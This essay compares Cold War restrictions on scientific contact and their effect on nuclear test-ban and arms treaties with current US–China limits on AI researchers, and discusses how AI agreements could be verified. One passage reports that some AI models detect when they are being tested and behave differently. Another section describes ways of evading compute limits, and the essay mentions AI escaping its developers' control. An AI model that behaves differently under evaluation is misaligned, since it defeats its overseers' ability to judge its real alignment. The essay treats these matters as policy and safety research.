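Fear is a better explanation for this effect than the 214 known investigations themselves, which involved far too few people to produce it directly. Even if all of those people belonged to the affected group, they would make up well under 1 percent of it. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some said they could legally continue, but that any mistake in their paperwork might bring intense scrutiny. The Soviet letter of 1947 about two cancer researchers discouraged contact in much the same way, though the penalties were far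 harsher.

Jia and colleagues could not tell whether citations fell because the work got worse or because other scientists became less willing to cite it. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024) that scientists in China began citing American research less often, while American citations of Chinese research stayed about the same on average. Americans with Chinese co-authors probably had more readers in China, so scientists there may account for some of their lost citations.

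Flynn and colleagues also found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. The productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11 percent.

It is unclear whether research in China also suffered. Jia and colleagues found that the fields where American collaborators lost the most grew more slowly in both countries, but Flynn and colleagues did not find the same decline in productivity among researchers in China. Flynn and colleagues probably have the better evidence here, since a field can slow down for many reasons. If they are right, the United States, which imposed the restrictions, suffered most of the measured harm.

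### Moving to safer subjects

Scientists can also respond by changing what they study. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 matched scientists whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. After 2019, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the others and moved further from their earlier topics. Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, switched from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

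Scientists who changed topics generally lost less money, but in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, those who changed topics lost even more. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of the scientists with Chinese co-authors had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the others. These departures were concentrated in fields including engineering and computing, a category too broad to show what happened to AI researchers.

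Some of the lost funding reflected scientists who had stopped applying for grants. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, reported by the news outlet KTVZ, many had considered leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants. The drop in visa refusals in the 1950s likewise partly reflected people who had stopped applying for visas.

### Why papers are a poor measure of treaties

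Based on these studies, cutting contact very likely slows the spread of ideas and reduces joint work. The studies cover different countries, periods and fields, and most of them support this conclusion. They are harder to apply to arms control because they measure published papers, citations, grants and careers. Some information relevant to arms control, such as the yields of nuclear tests, would not have appeared in a journal even if everyone had been free to travel.

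The studies also average over thousands of people, while the arms talks often depended on a few. A database of publications would not record Wiesner's conversation with Fedorov about inspections in 1962. It also would not show whether two scientists trust each other, unless they wrote a paper together.

The studies also do not count the leaks that restrictions prevented. Someone who believes that the China Initiative stopped valuable thefts could accept every estimate of lost papers and citations and still think the programme worthwhile. To test that belief, economists would need to know how much information would have leaked without the programme, and the Corson panel found in 1982 that even leaks that had happened were hard to trace.

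## Comparison of cases: did limits on contact delay or weaken agreements?

The Cold War produced only a handful of nuclear arms agreements, so a pattern among them could easily be a coincidence. It therefore helps to know beforehand what pattern to look for. Political scientists have offered three main accounts of why governments sign such agreements, and these differ on how much harm restricting contact between scientists could do.

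### Experts, state structure and power

Emanuel Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that leaders relied on experts' theories because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so there was no experience to learn from. He calls such experts an "epistemic community", a network of people with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. In his account, American experts worked out the idea of nuclear arms control among themselves. The American government then chose it as the basis for negotiations, and the idea spread to the Soviet Union and was included in the ABM Treaty.

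Adler's account gives East–West contact a smaller role than one might expect, because the experts it describes were a national group. Jerome Wiesner, for instance, was directing the staff of a government study, not talking to Soviet colleagues, when he concluded that no defence could really protect Americans in a nuclear war. Once Washington had adopted such ideas, diplomats could take them to Moscow as well as physicists could. If Adler is right, restrictions on contact do the most harm before any government backs an idea.

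In Evangelista's theory, the influence of foreign campaigners depends on the structure of the government they are trying to persuade. In a centralised state like the Soviet Union, only a few people can change policy and foreigners have trouble reaching them, but once those people accept a proposal, hardly anyone can block it. Campaigners have many more ways to reach policymakers in the United States, but many more people there can block a proposal. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, argues that disarmament campaigners from several countries had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. As the Soviet system opened up after 1989, they could promote their policies more freely but got fewer of them carried out.

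Papers in the Central Committee's archive show how restricted contact with Soviet scientists was. On 5 January 1960, soon after the technical talks in Geneva broke down, Rotblat wrote to Topchiev to propose a Pugwash meeting there that might help resolve the disagreements. On 26 January, Yevgeny Fedorov and the president of the Academy asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation. The party Secretariat took up the request on 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter. By then the American government had presented a new proposal.

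If Evangelista is right, keeping a few well-connected Soviet scientists at home could harm arms control more than stopping thousands of ordinary exchange visits, and more contact does not always produce more arms control. His theory explains what happens after leaders accept an idea more convincingly than it explains why they accept it.

Other scholars explain arms control mainly by power, cost and crisis. Structural realists, who explain states' behavior mainly by their relative power, would expect a government to sign when an arms race has become too expensive or too frightening, whatever its scientists have been discussing. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced the Soviet Union, but only a few basic accounts of its economic incentives. They count Evangelista's book among the studies of ideas. Their criticism is fair,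 because scientists will seem more important than they were if most researchers look only for their influence.

Costs and crises explain the dates of treaties fairly well but their terms badly. The Cuban missile crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to want a test ban, but it can't explain why Kennedy asked for seven inspections a year and Khrushchev offered three. Leaders also needed experts to tell them what a treaty would cost, and in 1959 the experts got this badly wrong.

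### The cases side by side

In this table, "contact" refers to the people working on the subject of each agreement, not to scientific exchange in general.

| Case | Contact | Data shared | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Open | Partly | Agreed network | Moscow wanted an agreed report |
| Technical talks, 1959 | Open, many of the same people | Yes, but each side disputed the other's analysis | No agreement | Soviet orders not to accept bad news about detection |
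| Comprehensive test ban, 1960–63 | Partly open, mostly in private | Little | Failed | Opposition to compromise at home |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Partly open, mostly in private | Not needed | In force 1963 | Cuban missile crisis |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Open to a small group | Arguments more than data | In force 1972 | Cost of a race in missile defences |
| SALT II, 1979 | Open, but Soviet diplomats knew little | Force totals, at the end | Signed, never in force | Invasion of Afghanistan |
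| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1980–85 | Mostly cut, except on arms control | No, Soviet yields stayed secret | Unratified | Bad relations in general |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1986–90 | Open, with work at both test sites | Yes | In force 1990 | Gorbachev |

The 1958 talks succeeded but the 1959 talks ended in a dispute, which shows that contact between scientists was not enough to secure agreement. SALT II also suggests this, since it failed to win ratification after a decade of wide scientific exchange.

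The two test bans of 1963 are the most useful comparison, because the same governments negotiated both in the same months and their scientists had the same chances to meet. The governments agreed on the limited ban, which needed no data from the other side's territory, but not on the comprehensive ban, which needed a good deal. This suggests that secrecy about data did more harm than limits on meetings, and that secrecy mattered only for agreements that could not work without the data. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty adds a little support, since the argument over Soviet yields lasted until the two sides measured explosions together. It adds only a little because so many other things changed after 1985.

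Scientists also influenced the limited ban without help from abroad. In 1957 Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete end to testing, and about 11,000 scientists around the world signed it within a few months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. American scientists then lobbied their own government and spoke to the press, neither of which required permission to leave the country.

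### Contact opens when leaders want agreement

The table has no case in which both leaders wanted a treaty that depended on shared data but kept their scientists apart. Such a case would be the best test, and it is missing because leaders who want a treaty tend to let their scientists meet.

Comparing the number of treaties signed in years with and without contact can be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that two governments want an agreement in ten years out of twenty. They let their scientists meet in eight of those ten years, but in only two of the other ten. Contact has no effect, and the governments sign a treaty in half of the years in which they want one. Four treaties then fall in the ten years with contact and one in the ten years without it. Anyone who simply counted treaties would conclude that contact had made them four times as likely.

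The effect of contact is hard to isolate in the historical record because Moscow tended to allow contact when it wanted an agreement. It sent its seismologists to Geneva in 1958, when it wanted an agreed report, but produced none in July 1963, after Khrushchev had settled for a partial ban. There is at least one exception. In December 1980 the Central Committee approved talks between the academies on arms control although relations were very poor, and the superpowers did not sign another nuclear arms treaty for seven years.

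Evangelista included failures in his comparison, which is much better than studying successes alone. His book follows nuclear testing, the size of the army and missile defence, first under Khrushchev and then under Brezhnev. In an earlier description of the project, he said that he compared issues with and without campaigners from abroad, and with and without a "window of opportunity", a time when leaders are open to a change of policy. But historians often identify such a window only because policy changed, and then the window explains very little about why it changed.

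Some entries in the table may also need to change as more archival evidence becomes available. Evangelista wrote in the ISSF forum that newer research on Soviet participants in Pugwash provides "a much richer story than I was able to tell".

### The ban that seismology could have supported

If restrictions on contact prevented any agreement, it was most likely the comprehensive test ban. American officials said in 1963 that they could not monitor such a ban well enough without inspections. Richards and Zavales found that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the standard those officials wanted, although nobody ever built the monitoring network that experts had proposed in 1958.

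Richards and Zavales estimate that the network's 170 control posts could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, well below the stated aim of magnitude 4. A magnitude 3 event produces waves a tenth the size of those from a magnitude 4 event. They base the estimate on later networks, including the one set up for the 1996 test-ban treaty, whose 50 main stations can detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Europe, Asia and North America. Those stations have better instruments than anyone had in 1958, so the original network would probably have needed some years and new equipment to do as well.

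Without a ban, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. Some of these were French, Chinese or Indian tests, which a treaty between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would not have stopped.

Official estimates in 1959 greatly overstated how many earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Romney had put the number of earthquakes above magnitude 4 at about 20,000 a year worldwide, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He had also underestimated the proposed network's ability to detect small tremors.

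A better way of identifying explosions accounted for much of the difference. The experts of 1958 had relied on the direction of a tremor's first motion, which background noise often hides. The method that worked compares the strength of body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with that of surface waves, which travel along the outside. An explosion makes much weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong body waves. One American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same body waves would have had about 6.1. The explosion's surface waves were therefore about 160 times smaller, though the difference is usually not so large.

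This method made it fairly simple for seismologists to sort events above magnitude 4.5. About 90 percent were too deep or too far out at sea to be anything but earthquakes, and seismologists could identify the rest by comparing the waves.

### What Soviet colleagues could have supplied

Freer contact would have helped most with the earthquake counts. Before 1962 the Americans estimated the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes by extrapolating from records made in 1932 and 1936. When they used newer records, their estimate for earthquakes above magnitude 4 fell from 600 a year to 170.

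Soviet seismologists must have had plenty of recent records of their own country's earthquakes. If they had routinely exchanged data with American seismologists, the Americans might have corrected the count of Soviet earthquakes by 1960, when Moscow was offering three inspections a year. The correction came in the summer of 1962, when Moscow was refusing all inspections.

In the technical talks of 1959, the Americans distrusted the first Soviet estimate of how many earthquakes were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. It was less than a third of the American estimate but, judging by the modern count, much closer to the truth. The Americans had some reason for their distrust, because the Soviets went on to cut the estimate by more than half. Years of ordinary correspondence might have made the Soviet figures more credible, or at least let the Americans check the records behind them.

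Soviet help was much less important for the method of comparing waves. American researchers published strong evidence for it in June 1963, six weeks before the Moscow negotiations, using more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions in and around Nevada and California. A shortage of money and of explosions to study had held them back. Before 1960 American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. Lloyd Berkner's panel then recommended about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, and Congress provided funding at that level.

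The nuclear tests that a ban would have stopped supplied the evidence that a ban could work. To agree on a ban in 1960, governments would have had to sign before they had that evidence or allow some explosions for research. This makes it harder to argue that a ban was within reach that year.

More data did not always make a ban look easier. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton explosion called Gnome in a salt formation in New Mexico. Its signals were encouragingly strong, but seismologists miscalculated its location. Under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed, inspectors would have searched an area that did not include the test. Seismologists also calculated its depth as about 130 kilometres instead of 350 metres, so those rules would have classed Gnome as an earthquake.

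### Opponents who wanted to keep testing

By the time of the Moscow talks, the American position no longer followed from the seismology. Newer data suggested that the Soviet Union would have only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75. According to Richards and Zavales, the American proposal of 1960 had probably meant inspecting 30 percent of unidentified events. That rate would now mean three to five inspections, not far above the two or three that Khrushchev had offered, but Washington still asked for seven. This was partly justified because its new draft treaty had dropped the magnitude threshold and so covered smaller tremors too, though people who wanted more inspections could always find another reason for them.

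Many opponents would not have accepted any realistic seismograph as good enough. A panel under Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, estimated that the proposed system would detect explosions in volcanic rock down to about 1.5 to 3 kilotons, but would miss tests of up to 10 or 20 kilotons in loose soil. Nitze said the Soviet Union could learn most of the important principles of weapons design from tests below those limits.

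Fear of hidden cavities also persisted after the evidence stopped supporting it. Berkner's panel had thought in 1959 that a cavity would make an explosion look about 10 times smaller, yet Romney told Congress in March 1963 that it could look 200 times smaller. The United States meanwhile planned to spend $3.2 million on a cavity for a test of just 100 tons. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, which suggests that a secret one would have been very hard to build.

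The weapons laboratories did not want to lose the tests. John Foster, director of the Livermore laboratory, opposed even the limited ban on military and technical grounds. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only if a vigorous underground programme continued. More contact with Soviet seismologists would have given the laboratory directors no reason to change their minds. Jacobson and Stein describe American policy as divided from the start between building nuclear weapons for security and trying to control them, and better seismology could help only with the second aim.

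The Senate approved the limited treaty by 80 votes to 19. A comprehensive treaty would have needed two thirds of those 99 votes, or 66, so it would have failed if 15 of the limited treaty's supporters had voted against it. At least that many probably would have, because the laboratories and the Joint Chiefs opposed a comprehensive treaty.

Events after 1963 also suggest that seismology was not the main obstacle to a comprehensive test ban. Monitoring had reached the required standard by about 1970, but in 1974 the superpowers agreed only to limit tests to 150 kilotons. They discussed a full ban briefly later in the decade, and the negotiations that produced one did not start until 1994.

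One reply is that 1963 was a rare opportunity, because the leaders in Washington, London and Moscow all seemed to want a full test ban. On this view, better knowledge five years later came too late, because by then both superpowers had large underground testing programmes and many people whose careers depended on them. This is plausible, and it is the best argument that contact restrictions did lasting harm.

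Even so, freer contact would have led to a comprehensive ban only if four other things had also happened. The Americans had to receive Soviet earthquake records by about 1960 and believe them. Washington had to accept about three inspections, Moscow had to agree on how they would work, and two thirds of the Senate had to approve. If each step had an even chance, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. The steps are not independent, since trusted data would have made the later ones easier, but an even chance of Senate approval is optimistic. A reasonable guess is that contact restrictions reduced the chance of a comprehensive ban in the early 1960s by between a few and ten percentage points.

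## Current rules and reports: limits on contact between AI researchers

China now requires some of its leading AI researchers to get government approval before they go abroad, according to Bloomberg News, much as the Soviet Union did with its physicists. American limits work mainly through visas, export rules and sanctions. Most of these are public, but much of what outsiders know about the Chinese limits comes from anonymous sources.

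### Permission to leave China

The Chinese limits began as advice. In March 2025, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*, Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. Officials were worried about leaks, theft of technology and American recruiters. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that the advice was not a ban.

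That same month, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was holding the passports of some research staff. Chinese state-owned companies commonly hold senior executives' passports, but DeepSeek is private.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had replaced its travel advice with a requirement that founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek get approval for trips abroad (published in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials were choosing people for their importance to the country and not just for their rank or employer. Some engineers had already been required to report their travel plans, but not necessarily to wait for approval. It was unclear how many people the new requirement covered.

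By late September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report. Requiring approval sounds milder than the Soviet refusal to let Sergei Polikanov take his family to CERN, but officials could use the requirement in the same way.

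China's industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions for either report. The two reports are consistent, but both come from Bloomberg and possibly from the same people, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The evidence for the exit bans is stronger because they rest on official rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026. According to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, the rules let the authorities bar from leaving any citizen thought to endanger the country's industrial or technological security. An exit ban stops a particular person from leaving at all, unlike the approval requirement, under which a person must ask before each trip.

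Earlier in 2026, before these rules, the authorities reportedly barred two co-founders of Manus from leaving China while investigating the company's $2 billion sale to the American company Meta. Manus is an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. The dispute was about ownership rather than scientific meetings, but any Chinese founder with foreign contacts would have noticed it.

### American visas and export rules

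The main American visa rule aimed at Chinese researchers is a presidential proclamation of May 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. The rule excludes people based on where they have studied or worked, as the laws of the 1950s excluded people based on which organisations they had joined.

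On 28 May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields", which he did not define. Within weeks President Trump said that Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. Rubio's announcement stated official policy, but it is weak evidence of how many AI researchers lost their visas.

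The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Washington has investigated a growing number of Chinese scientists already in the United States over alleged ties to organisations in China. Such investigations probably deter many more people than they involve, as the studies of American life scientists suggest.

Export law can still apply to a conversation, as the American Vacuum Society found in 1980. The regulations exempt published work and fundamental research, so researchers don't need a licence to discuss a published AI paper. But an engineer may need one to explain an unpublished chip-making process to a Chinese colleague.

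In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, the numbers a model learns in training. In May it said it would not enforce that rule. Its newer restrictions are on hardware. On 16 November 2026 it moved to further limit China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These rules make it harder for Chinese researchers to train large models, but do not stop them from talking to Americans.

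### The sanctions dispute at NeurIPS

In March 2026, sanctions law nearly split the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main AI conferences. Researchers from both countries publish papers there, and companies look for recruits. A California foundation runs the conference, so it has to obey American law.

On 23 March the organisers published a handbook saying they would refuse submissions from anyone on the US Treasury's list of "Specially Designated Nationals", with whom Americans may not do business. They would also refuse submissions from anyone they reasonably believed to represent or be affiliated with a listed organisation. In earlier years they had usually dealt with such cases one by one, after accepting a paper, according to the Taiwanese report *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議* (UDN, 2026).

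The Chinese response was quick:

- On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on researchers to stop submitting papers and reviewing for the conference.
- On 26 March the Chinese Association of Automation did the same and said it would drop NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences.
- On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the largest federation of its kind in the country, stopped taking applications for money to attend. It also said that NeurIPS papers would no longer count as representative work in its own evaluations.

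NeurIPS apologised on 27 March. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) quotes the conference blaming a "miscommunication" with its lawyers and saying it had updated a link and clarified the policy. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and plainly welcomed the story, but the statements it quotes are public and others could check them.

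The handbook's link may have been the real problem. UDN, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, named Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC as companies on the list. In 2021, however, the Treasury had put all five on a different list, which stops Americans from investing in them but does not ban other dealings. If the link led to a search of both lists, the handbook would have seemed to exclude far more people than the law required. The apology did not remove the legal limit, since NeurIPS still welcomed only "compliant" institutions and individuals.

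Even a short-lived rule of this kind can affect careers. A doctoral student in the United States reported facing "soft restrictions" when looking for work there because of an internship at a Chinese institution that later came under sanctions.

### Secrecy inside companies

AI companies also restrict what their staff can share. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months and had made it harder for researchers to get approval to publish. In July the newspaper reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after DeepSeek's success, partly by limiting which projects employees could know about. Both articles relied largely on unnamed insiders.

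These rules restrict contact with everyone outside the company, so a researcher at OpenAI can't talk freely to one at Google or to one in Beijing. They affect contact between the United States and China because much of the most advanced work now happens inside companies. A Chinese visitor could get an American visa, meet the right person and still learn only what was already published.

### The official dialogue

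The two governments have meanwhile begun to talk about AI themselves. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The first session was in the United States that September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, led the session.

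After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Another exchange is due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one.

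In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing tests would have to involve the people who run them. Some of those on the Chinese side probably need approval to travel, but if their government wants them to attend, it can give that approval, as Moscow did in 1958.

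The incident channel was still mostly a plan in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements had not specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report of 19 November, said the details were still to be settled.

Trump and Xi met again that day, in Shenzhen. Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent told an American broadcaster that the leaders had also agreed that AI should not take major military actions without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi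 embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI in general terms. The 1962 quarrel over inspections began with spoken assurances that each side remembered differently, so a written agreement would be safer.

The exchange due by November was separate from the Shenzhen summit. On 21 November, UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed a second session for 27 November. That session had not yet taken place on 24 November, when Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. It is therefore unclear whether the governments met their deadline.

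### Meetings of scientists

The closest thing to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings of senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere that began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval. Their statement cited Cold War cooperation as a precedent. They met in Shanghai in July 2025. Chinese scientists need no permission to attend a meeting in China, an advantage Soviet scientists also had at the House of Scientists in Moscow in 1967.

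A meeting in Singapore in April 2025 was more technical. More than 100 participants, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions, worked on a list of priorities for AI safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them afterwards. It identifies subjects on which rivals would gain by sharing results, but it is not binding.

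Ordinary conferences bring together far more people. NeurIPS (2026) is due to meet in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris. A Chinese researcher who cannot get an American visa can attend in Australia or France, but will not meet the Americans who choose Atlanta.

### Cold War counterparts

| Limit or channel | Date | Status | Nearest Cold War counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
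| Advice against visiting the US | March 2025 | Reported advice | Officials asking Medvedev to decline a lecture |
| Approval for Chinese researchers' trips | May 2026 | Reported requirement | Soviet exit permission |
| Approval for their families | September 2026 | Reported requirement | Polikanov's family |
| Chinese exit bans | 15 September 2026 | Official rules | Travel bans on people who knew secrets |
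| American visa limits | 2020 and 2025 | Proclamation and announcement | The 1950 and 1952 Acts |
| American export rules | In force | Law | The bubble-memory conference of 1980 |
| NeurIPS sanctions clause | March 2026 | Conference policy, since clarified | Papers withdrawn in San Diego in 1982 |
| Company secrecy | 2025 | Reported company policy | Need-to-know rules in the wartime bomb project |
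| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Since 2023 | Private | Pugwash |
| Singapore meeting | April 2025 | Unofficial | Conference of Experts, without government instructions |
| US–China dialogue | Since September 2026 | Official | Early test-ban talks |
| Incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | Official, details unsettled | The Moscow–Washington hotline |

The reported Chinese requirement closely resembles Soviet exit permission for the people it covers, but it applies to selected people rather than every citizen. Large numbers of Chinese students and researchers still work in American universities. But those selected are the founders and senior engineers who know most about China's best systems, and an agreement on AI would depend heavily on their knowledge.

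## Costs and benefits of similar limits for agreements on AI

An agreement to limit AI would depend on measurements that neither the United States nor China could easily make without the other's help. Restrictions on contact between scientists could make those measurements harder to agree on, slow the spread of arguments for restraint and leave each government less sure of the other's intentions. They could also stop leaks, which can do more damage in AI than in seismology.

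### What the two sides would have to measure

Training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so many proposals limit the computing used for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement, starts from a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The parties could express this threshold as a total number of operations or as a speed, and they would have to agree on which chips to track.

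Counting chips is the easiest part of verifying an agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. They would then have to confirm that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40 percent of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data.

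- One chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day.
- A data centre with 50,000 chips reaches the limit in 58 days.
- A data centre with 5,000 chips needs about 580 days.

Ten sites with only 5,000 chips each, which inspectors might decide to ignore, could together reach the limit in 58 days if the links between them were fast enough. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that a ban on large runs would encourage cheats to spread the work across sites like this.

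The estimated number of operations also depends on how close to top speed the chips run. If American engineers think Chinese chips run at 40 percent of their top speed and Chinese engineers say 20 percent, the Americans will estimate 10²⁶ operations for 58 days of work and the Chinese will estimate half that. The dispute over Soviet test yields was similar. Engineers from both countries could narrow the disagreement by running a known program on the chips together, much as the American and Soviet governments measured nuclear explosions together in 1988.

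Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the problem in two. Inspectors must check that a country used its declared computing as it claimed, and that it has no undeclared computing, such as a hidden data centre. The paper describes six ways to do this:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
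- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

Baker and colleagues think chip features, devices and sensors could each eventually be enough to verify compliance. But until researchers solve a long list of technical problems, a determined country could probably get around them.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, so they could start soonest, but contact restrictions would hurt them most. An inspector will learn little from an engineer whose government forbids him to talk to foreigners. A treaty could make an exception for inspectors, though engineers who had spent years under a ban might be afraid to use it.

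Testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, is even less settled. The result can depend on the version of the model, the tools it has and how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, so two competent teams can disagree about the same model. Some models also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which outside testers concluded that this made their results unreliable as evidence of a model's real alignment. Governments that developed their tests separately would have as much reason to disagree about the results as the seismologists had in 1959.

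### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of joint research. It might advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They then compare four areas:

| Area | Example | A main worry | Judgement |
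|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend standards to their own advantage | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build harmful systems | Harder |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's abilities | Methods that draw out dangerous abilities also improve a model | Harder |

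These judgements aren't based on measurements, but the reasoning is sound. Confirming how much computing a training run used is unlikely to help anyone improve a model. The worst risk in joint verification work is probably that one partner hides a flaw in the tools and later uses it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find bugs.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that publishing also carries a risk, because evaders could use research on verification as a guide. The American government had the same worry about the cavity theory in 1959, but keeping the theory secret also shut out scientists who might have found flaws in it.

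Simple safety technology is the easiest to share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing more complex technology required close technical cooperation and much more trust. Devices that monitor AI chips are complex, so short visits by a few approved delegates would probably not be enough to develop them jointly.

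More recent work also favours cooperation. The second Singapore meeting, on 18–19 May 2026, produced a new list of research priorities. Bengio and colleagues describe some verification methods, risk standards and risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. This is more optimistic about evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues were, although Bengio helped write both papers. The two views are compatible if rivals agree on what level of risk is unacceptable but keep their most sensitive tests secret.

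The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Staff at the leading companies of both countries could therefore still work on a common text in the same month that Bloomberg reported China's approval requirement. The list of contributors does not show who travelled, since participants could also comment in writing.

### Arguments and intentions

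The closest counterpart to the argument against missile defences is that winning a race to build very powerful AI might not protect the winner, because a system that escaped its developers' control could endanger everyone. Leaders of the United States and China have made statements consistent with this argument. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At Shenzhen two years later, Xi told Trump that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

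Neither government has taken this as a reason to stop racing. After Shenzhen, Scott Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

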